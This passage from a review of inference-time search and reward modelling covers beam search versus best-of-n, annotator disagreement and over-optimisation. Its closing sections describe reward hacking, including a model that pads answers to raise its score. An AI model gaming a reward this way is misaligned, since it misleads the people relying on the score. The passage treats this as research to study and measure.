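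Zhang and colleagues tested the result on a model with 8 billion parameters. Both best-of-n and beam search raised its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also raised its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatically graded test of helpfulness, by more than 3 percentage points. Pruning therefore had no clear advantage over choosing among finished answers. STAIR also doesn't solve the problem of dividing up an essay, because only the reasoning was divided into steps and the model wrote the final answer as a single block.

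### One step of beam search and one of a particle method

Suppose a process reward model scores four partial letters, A to D, after their second and third sentences.

| Letter | Score after two sentences | Score after three | Ratio | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 44% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 22% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 22% |

Beam search with a width of two keeps the two letters with the highest current scores, A and D, and deletes B and C. The model then writes two different fourth sentences for each remaining letter, which brings the total back to four. The software scores these four and again keeps two.

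The particle method in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) weights each letter by the ratio of its new score to its old one. Earlier rounds have already favoured letters with high scores, so using the full score each time would count the same merit repeatedly. The ratios here add up to 4.5, so A's chance of selection on each draw is 2/4.5, or 44%. The software makes four independent draws, and the same letter can come up more than once. The model then adds one sentence to each of the four letters drawn.

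On average, A gets 1.8 copies, but it has about a 10% chance of disappearing, whereas beam search would certainly have kept it. C has a 38% chance of surviving, which is useful if the process reward model has underrated it.

### How pruning errors add up

In both methods, a good letter has to survive every step. If the letter that would have turned out best has a 95% chance of surviving each of 10 steps, and the steps are independent, it has about a 60% chance of surviving them all. At 90% per step, that chance falls to about 35%. To keep the best letter 95% of the time over 10 steps, the search would need to keep it about 99.5% of the time at each step.

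Losing the best letter may not matter much if the second-best is nearly as good. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a process reward model that gives a letter a low score for an unusual opening will probably do so again at later steps. Still, best-of-n selects only once, after the whole letter is available, while pruning selects many times with less information.

### When search does worse than sampling

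In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which simply generates complete solutions. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

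Two kinds of model guided the search: value models, trained on the final answers of sampled solutions, and process reward models, trained on automatically generated step labels. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling with one finished solution. It was behind at 16 solutions, and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, search guided by a value model lost its lead at 4 solutions.

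The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Guide | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

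The comparison was generous to search, which generated eight possible next steps for every path it kept, while repeated sampling generated one.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search guided by a value model failed to solve. They completed each partial solution 4 or 16 times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, the search had at least one viable partial solution at some step but discarded every viable one. In the rest, the model had failed to produce one.

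Individual selections were more accurate when the search relied less on the original scores. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, improved accuracy by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Completing each partial solution once and using only the same value model's score for the finished version improved it by 1.7 to 6 points, so the model was evidently better at judging finished solutions than unfinished ones. Yu and colleagues did not test whether either change was enough for the whole search to regain its lead.

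Coverage counts a correct solution even if nothing identifies it as correct. This suits tasks where a program can check all 32 solutions, but a person who wants one letter of condolence needs a way to choose it. The experiments by Cinquin and colleagues are closer to the second case, because a process reward model also chose the final answer. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 was correct 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best version of beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so better selection could have helped best-of-8 too.

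Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the scores of partial solutions predicted correct answers. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best on average among the tree searches. The researchers tested only one language model with one process reward model, so other pairs might do better.

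The basic problem should also arise with human judgment. Both studies used checkable answers to train the guides and grade the results, but during the search a learned model still had to predict how each partial solution would end. A process reward model for letters would have to make the same kind of prediction, but its training labels would be less reliable because they would come from a reward model instead of known answers.

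The size of the loss in mathematics probably doesn't apply to tasks like writing a letter. A mathematics search that discards every workable path gets no credit, but many different letters may be acceptable, so an early mistake may make the result only slightly worse. The blockwise best-of-n results from Beirami and colleagues are also more encouraging, because choosing among short continuations needed far fewer candidates than choosing among complete responses for a similar trade-off.

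### How accurate the step scores must be

Zhu and Lu ask when an imperfect process reward model is good enough. Their search is meant to return each output with probability proportional to its reference-model probability times a positive final score. If that score is exp(λ × reward), soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution as n grows.

In this setting, the true value of a partial output equals the average value after one more step, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write each step. If a partly written letter is equally likely to continue in two ways, with values of 0.6 and 0.2, its current value is 0.4. The Bellman error, ε, measures how far a process reward model departs from this rule. At every partial output, the model's score and its average score after one more step agree to within a factor of 1 + ε.

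Zhu and Lu prove that a particle method comes within a distance δ of the target distribution if the number of particles is at least

N = L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

Here T is the number of steps and L is the largest factor by which the score can change in one step. The important part is the power of 1 + ε, which is about 300 with 30 steps and an error of 1/30. With 300 steps and an error of 1/300, it is about 390. But if the error stays at 1/30 while the output grows to 300 steps, the power exceeds 10²⁵. The computation needed for search therefore grows as a power of the length, rather than exponentially, provided that the error shrinks at least in proportion to 1/T.

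The number of particles can still be large. With L = 2, δ = 0.1, 30 steps and an error of 1/30, the formula gives nearly three million. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real search may need far fewer.

Zhu and Lu also construct a case in which no method can be fast. For example, a letter might have 30 sentences, with two equally likely options for each. For the first 20 sentences, every partial letter has the same score. After that, the score doubles with each sentence if the first 20 followed one hidden sequence, and halves if they didn't. There are about a million possible openings (2²⁰), and letters with the hidden one account for just over half of the target distribution. Even a method with a fairly loose accuracy requirement would have to try about 175,000 openings. For a letter of 60 sentences, the number rises to about 180 billion.

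In this example, the score is never wrong by more than a factor of 2 from one step to the next. But the errors all compound in the same direction, so after 20 sentences the score of the right opening is too low by a factor of 1,024. Zhu and Lu extend the result to smaller errors and find that the minimum amount of search grows as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For these smaller errors, their construction requires a fractional number of options at each step. They describe this generalisation as easy but don't spell it out. Few real letters give no sign of their quality for the first two-thirds of their length, although a joke or a detective story may come closer.

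Software can test the averaging rule on sample texts without human readers, but it can't check every possible partial output, which the theorem requires. The final score in the theorem can also come from a reward model trained on human choices. The guarantee then covers only how closely the search follows that model, and following it too closely can cause over-optimisation.

### Going back a step

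Scores can also be accurate but late. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each partial output receives the score that was correct one step earlier. All the options for the next step then have the same score, so a method that builds a single output by using these scores to choose each step produces exactly what the reference model would have produced. The scores show whether the previous step was a mistake, but by then the method can't undo it.

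The proposed remedy, VGB, lets the search backtrack: at each move, it can add a step or delete the last one. The chance of adding a step is proportional to the reference model's probability of writing it multiplied by the score of the longer output, and the chance of deleting is proportional to the current output's score. If the final scores are exact and every partial score is within a fixed factor of the true value, the search approaches the target distribution. The factor doesn't have to shrink as the output gets longer. In the basic version, the total work grows roughly as the cube of the output's length.

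Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks that a program can check, including balanced brackets and short tests for Python code. On the bracket task, no setting of blockwise best-of-n that they tried beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. Across their experiments, though, VGB's benefits mostly required extra computation.

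## When raters disagree with each other and with themselves

A search can follow its final score very closely, but a score that comes from people depends on who gave the verdicts and when. Suppose two readers compare the same two letters of condolence and choose differently. One of them may have been close to guessing and might pick the other letter next week. One may have made a mistake by a standard they both accept, such as missing that a letter names the wrong person. Or both may have read carefully, and one likes short formal letters while the other likes long warm ones.

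Reward models usually treat all of this disagreement as label noise, meaning random error around one true preference. More votes average out a reader's inconsistency, and they correct mistakes if different readers make different ones. But if readers have different tastes, more votes only show which taste is more common.

### How often people agree

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), quotes a 2020 figure of 76% agreement on summaries and a 2022 figure of 73% agreement between annotators on answers to general instructions.

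Newer figures for agreement are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

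The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any model trained on these labels can do. This limit is usually too low. If 83% of raters favour the same report in each pair, two randomly chosen raters agree about 72% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random rater 83% of the time. The limit would be correct only if raters were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

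Full agreement is rarer when there are more raters or more labels to choose from, so these rates are hard to compare across studies. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three annotators four possible labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, compared with 6.25% expected from random guessing, and all three differed on 8.3%, compared with 37.5%. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

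Agreement also depends on the form of the question. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators judging aesthetics agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores from 1 to 5. Each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. A strict annotator marks down both items in a pair, so strictness has little effect on a comparison.

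### The same person, asked twice

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%), but with so few comparisons, that difference could be chance.

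A rater's standards can change gradually. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months. Most changes were a single point, and agreement between the two rounds was moderate (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. Averaging the two rounds would therefore mix an earlier standard with a later one.

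In other cases there may be no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one annotator had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers people give when they have no opinion but have to answer. Another 32% were preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. The classification rests on the researchers' own reading of a small sample.

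Inconsistent annotators can also shift the average rating in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such annotators would produce a better reward model.

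Asking raters the same question more than once helps separate inconsistency from lasting differences between them. If their lapses are independent, raters can agree with themselves more often than with each other only if they differ in some lasting way. If raters match their own earlier answers 75% of the time and each other's answers 73% of the time, most of their disagreement comes from inconsistency. If they instead match their own answers 95% of the time, with agreement between raters still at 73%, most of it comes from lasting differences.

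Even when raters disagree consistently, they may be interpreting the question differently rather than differing in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who understand "helpful" in different ways: some as informative, some as emotionally supportive and others as easy to act on. Each would give the same answers a week later, but to a different question from the others. The remedy would be clearer instructions.

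*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check an annotator's consistency without having them judge the same pair twice. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has been inconsistent, perhaps through carelessness or by judging one pair on grammar and the next on tone.

### Why careful raters differ

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mainly from real users. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where they expressed only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair.

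| Class | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What an ambiguous prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model said it could do | 4% | 4% |
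| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. These percentages are imprecise because the researchers agreed only moderately about why the raters had disagreed.

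Written principles don't remove such differences, because people rank the principles differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An answer could list the possible illnesses accurately, send the user to a doctor or try to reduce the user's anxiety. Annotators could accept all three aims and still prefer different answers. But Buyl and colleagues also found that annotators in two safety datasets frequently made arbitrary choices, so differences in how people rank principles explain only part of the disagreement.

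How much raters agree can change as the candidates improve. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals ranked and scored AI-generated images, videos, web pages and apps. They agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement about advertising images rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for final refinements, where they paid more attention to checkable matters such as typography. For landing pages it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage all four models were producing pages that worked, and the professionals increasingly chose by personal preference. A search may also reduce agreement by removing the broken candidates and leaving a choice that is largely one of taste.

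### What 73% agreement would do to a search

To see how much disagreement could harm a search, suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that raters make independent errors, and that every pair is equally difficult. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

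With 73% agreement, a rater picks the better candidate with probability p = 0.84. If one such rater judges each match in a knockout among 16 candidates, the best candidate has to win four matches in a row, which happens with probability 0.84⁴, or 0.50. If three raters vote on each match, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or 0.93, and the best candidate wins the knockout with probability 0.75.

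| Votes per match | Majority is right | Best of 16 wins | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 15 |
| 3 | 93% | 75% | 45 |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 75 |

The same errors affect the grading of results. Best-of-16 with a perfect judge has a win rate of 94% against a single sample. If raters who are right 84% of the time do the grading, they prefer the selected answer when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong. The measured win rate is

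0.94 × 0.84 + 0.06 × 0.16 = 0.80

Even a system that always gave the better answer would have a measured win rate of only 84%. A measured win rate of 60% would correspond to a real one of about 65%.

Each assumption matters. If some pairs are easier than others, 73% agreement is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 73% to 84%. The average would be 73% if every rater judged the same 46% of pairs correctly and guessed at random on the rest. The best candidate also tends to meet its strongest rivals late in the knockout, where raters are more likely to choose wrongly, although losing to a candidate that is almost as good does little harm. If raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they make the same mistakes, and extra votes don't help.

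The biggest assumption is that a correct answer exists. Suppose instead that nobody makes a mistake, but in every pair 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two random people would again agree 73% of the time, so an agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish error from taste. In that case, the measured 80% would need no correction, because it would be the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the selected answer.

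### Majorities without a shared best answer

Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a short letter and 40% always prefer a long one. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this split exactly, with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it gives everyone the short letter, and 40% of readers get the one they like less. Soft best-of-n with λ = 1 would return the short letter 60% of the time. On average, only 52% of readers would then get the letter they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% under best-of-n. Doing better than 60% requires information about which letter each reader prefers.

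Collecting more votes can hide disagreement if developers keep only the majority's choice. A panel of three picks the short letter 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on the larger panel's choices would rate the short letter as almost certainly better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained a reward model to predict combined helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between paired answers when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most raters saw a tie, and 1.22 when raters were divided. They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range can signal disagreement. These models distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones better, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

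If the majority preferences of three raters form a Condorcet cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), the result of a search depends on the order of comparison. Suppose the software compares two letters and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever pair it starts with, the letter left out of the first comparison wins. This happens even though every rater is consistent and repeating any comparison would give the same 2–1 result.

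Such cycles need not be rare. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. Because the divisions were random, this figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur among real readers. They also proved that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so developers can look for cycles by checking groups of three answers.

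### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how inconsistent labels affect best-of-n by comparing human labels with simulated ones of different consistency. The models it used are long out of date.

The researchers wanted to replace human labellers with prompted language models at about a fiftieth of the cost. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 examples and had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. The prompted models chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They used the reward model for best-of-n and for several training methods, then measured each method's win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 other instructions. To check the simulation, they repeated the work with 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The simulated and human versions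 ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

A single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. This is further below 73% than it looks, because a majority's judgment is less noisy than one person's. Under the assumptions of the knockout example, 66% agreement with a majority of three corresponds to about 62% agreement between two individuals.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as a person did, but its labels were much more consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. To imitate people, they built a pool of 13 simulated labellers from three OpenAI models with various prompts. The pool's variability was 0.26, and flipping 25% of its labels for training raised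 this to 0.43.

With human labels, more search raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it, a pattern called over-optimisation. The noisy simulated labels also produced it. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than the leading training method, contrary to the human results.

Further simulations showed that the flipped labels were mainly responsible for the over-optimisation. The pool of 13 labellers caused none without flips, while the single GPT-4 prompt caused it once the researchers flipped some of its labels. When they compared flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, more search began to lower the win rate at 25%, and the effect generally grew with the share of flips. This is good evidence that random label errors can cause over-optimisation, but it doesn't show that they explain all of it with real people, who also have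 biases that random flips don't imitate.

The paper labels its main human result for best-of-n inconsistently. One table lists a win rate of 50.7% for best-of-1024, while another lists 51% for best-of-16. Best-of-16 is almost certainly the correct label, because the text also attributes the 51% to best-of-16, the appendix puts the best n at around 16, and its list of answer lengths for methods trained on human labels includes best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-128 but not best-of-1024.

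Before selection, the model's win rate was 44%, so choosing among 16 answers added about 7 percentage points. Selection also doubled the average answer length, from 278 to about 565 characters. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so length may account for some of the improvement.

Consistent labels were also better for training than noisy simulated ones. When people graded models trained by reinforcement learning, the one trained on noisy simulated labels had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the starting model. The one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels reached 50%, and the one trained on human labels, which were inconsistent, reached 55%.

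### How an accurate reward model can still mislead a search

Shen and colleagues seem to contradict this. They flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy was largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

Their own figures show a somewhat larger loss. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random guessing is right half the time, so even a small drop can matter. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 65% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

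Still, accuracy does hold up well, because random flips shrink a preference without reversing it. If people prefer A with probability P and a share f of the labels is flipped, the share of labels favouring A is

f + (1 − 2f) × P

With P = 0.73 and f = 0.25, this is 0.615. A still scores higher, but the gap between the two scores falls from 1 to about 0.47. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage. When they flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't reflect the smaller gap.

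Shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't affect best-of-n either. But the reward model learns from a limited number of labels, and the resulting errors don't shrink along with the preferences. With 25% of labels flipped, developers need at least four times as many comparisons to estimate a preference equally well, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons gave at most as much information as 2,500 clean ones. Shen and colleagues used larger datasets, with 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

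Search also favors unusual candidates, which barely affect a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose one candidate in 200 is of a kind that the reward model greatly overrates. Such candidates appear in only about 1% of random pairs, so overrating them can lower measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But at least one appears in 8% of pools of 16 candidates and in 99% of pools of 1,024, where it may well be selected. Only about 100 of 10,000 training pairs would include such a candidate, and flipping a quarter of those labels makes the mistake harder to correct.

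So a reward model can be nearly as accurate as before on ordinary pairs but much less safe to search against. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Random flips are also a crude imitation of human error, since they reverse obvious choices as often as close ones. Real raters probably make more of their errors on close pairs, and those errors would do less damage for the same number of wrong labels.

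### Judges for one person

When people disagree because they want different things, the software can use a different judge for each person. UserAlign does this within one request by asking the user to compare candidates. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the user's past choices and any stated preferences, so the user doesn't have to answer new questions each time.

P-GenRM is a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring. It first describes what a particular user seems to want in the current situation, since the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. It then turns the description into weighted criteria and scores each candidate against them.

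A personal judge has less data than a shared one, and a person's past choices are sometimes inconsistent. P-GenRM tries to reduce both problems. It infers the user's criteria several times and averages the resulting scores. It also scores the candidates according to the preferences of similar users, averages those scores, and adds the two averages. For example, if two letters average 8 and 6 on the user's own criteria, and 5 and 8 on those of similar users, their totals are 13 and 14, so the second letter wins even though the user's own criteria favor the first. Using similar users' preferences should help most with new users, whose own preferences the software can only guess at, but it can also override an unusual taste.

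The reported gains are modest. P-GenRM improved on earlier results by an average of 2.31% on tests of personalised reward models, and the repeated scoring and borrowing added about 3%.

Giving a model facts about a person doesn't guarantee an answer that person will prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers written with and without access to stored facts about them. When the model was instructed to use those facts where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the unpersonalised one 41.9%. When it was instructed to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges that could see the same facts chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the users did, so a search using one of these judges would tend to return answers that were more personalised than users wanted.

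The researchers then trained a judge on the participants' choices, using features such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted the choices of people whose data wasn't used in training 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a prompted language model and 58.8% on average for existing reward models. They tested it only on 291 pairs in which a participant had called one answer much better, because participants were too inconsistent in their slight preferences.

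## Why more candidates can make the chosen answer worse

Drawing more candidates can lower the quality of the answer a search returns, even if nothing else changes. When this happens, the selected answer's proxy reward keeps rising with the number of candidates, n, while its true reward falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Diminishing returns are a milder problem because they never make the answer worse. If a perfect judge chooses among outputs whose true rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-4 improves on a single sample by 1.03 standard deviations on average, best-of-16 by 1.77 and best-of-64 by 2.34. Each fourfold increase adds less than the one before, so extra candidates eventually stop being worth the computation.

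### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder is often someone who overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. This is called the winner's curse. Similarly, the candidate with the highest score is often one that the reward model scores too high.

In the simplest version, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues give the average true reward of outputs with a proxy score of s:

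average true reward = s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The table shows the averages when both variances are 1.

| Candidates (n) | Proxy reward of the chosen answer | True reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
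| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With this kind of error, adding candidates makes the score exaggerate the chosen answer's quality more, but the true reward never falls. An answer that falls short of its score is therefore not evidence of over-optimisation. The true reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that this kind of error could not fully explain the results.

### What makes the true reward fall

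Because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, its average result depends on a single curve, which shows the average true reward of outputs at each proxy rank (the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this curve to work out when more candidates lower the average true reward. This never happens if the curve rises all the way to the top rank, but it eventually happens if the curve falls near the top.

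The number of candidates at which the chosen answer starts to get worse depends on where in its ranking the reward model stops matching human judgment. The highest-scoring candidate comes from the top 1% of that ranking 4% of the time with 4 candidates, 15% with 16 and 47% with 64. A reward model that is badly wrong only in its top 1% would therefore look fine in a small search.

One cause of such a bend is heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A letter of condolence can get an extremely high score because it is good or because the error is large. Suppose half of all letters are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A letter that scores 10 is then either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10. The table gives the chance that this letter is good under three error distributions.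 Normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. Laplace errors become about 2.7 times less likely with each extra unit of size. The probability of the heavy-tailed errors falls with the fourth power of their size.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

If the errors have heavy tails, an error of 100 is only about 4% less likely than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the letter is good.

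Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever the true reward has an upper and a lower limit and the error is independent of it. As the number of candidates, n, grows, the true reward of the chosen answer approaches its maximum if the errors are normally distributed, and levels off below the maximum if they follow a Laplace distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of a single random sample, so if the search improved the true reward at first, that reward must eventually fall.

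The true reward can keep rising until the number of candidates is very large, and only then fall. Gui and colleagues simulated searches with up to 512 candidates and errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as a setting called its degrees of freedom increases. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation they tried between proxy and true reward. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. So even if the true reward rises up to the largest number of candidates tested, it may still fall with more.

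Even normal errors can do harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. To see how this works with letters, let half of them be good, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The bad letters' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. This reward model would prefer the good letter in 71% of pairs containing one of each, which is respectable. But best-of-n would give these results:

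| Candidates (n) | Chance that the chosen letter is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 256 | 36% |

Bad letters score lower on average, but their scores vary more, so they receive most of the highest scores. Only about 12% of letters that score 5 are good. How often a good letter outscores a bad one determines the result when there are two candidates, but with hundreds, the result depends on which group has more extreme high scores.

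Real reward models show signs of this. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a math or programming problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

### When a useful clue stops working

A third cause is that a reward model relies on a feature that usually goes with quality, but not in unusual outputs. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A large search will then find answers that are far too long.

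Stiennon and colleagues found that their own reward models sometimes scored the worse of two summaries higher. They took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, although the posters weren't asking for advice. Their reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, perhaps because so many other posts in its training data did ask for advice. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about 26% of the time. But when one summary was the post's title and the other was the same title written twice, the larger model scored the repeated title higher 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

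These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results in terms of the four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors as well as quality | The winner's curse |
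| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones | Longer answers are better, but only up to a point |
| Causal | The feature goes with quality but doesn't produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative |
| Adversarial | The model that writes the outputs manipulates the score | A model pads its answers in order to score higher |

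Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. They did not expect adversarial effects because they considered their GPT-3 models too weak to use adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### Early measurements with human graders

Stiennon and colleagues published some of the earliest curves of this kind with human graders. They used reinforcement learning to train several summarising models against an early version of their reward model, some more heavily than others. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

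That experiment changed the model instead of searching for better outputs. Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries, using either a reward model or ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, to select the best one. Human preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

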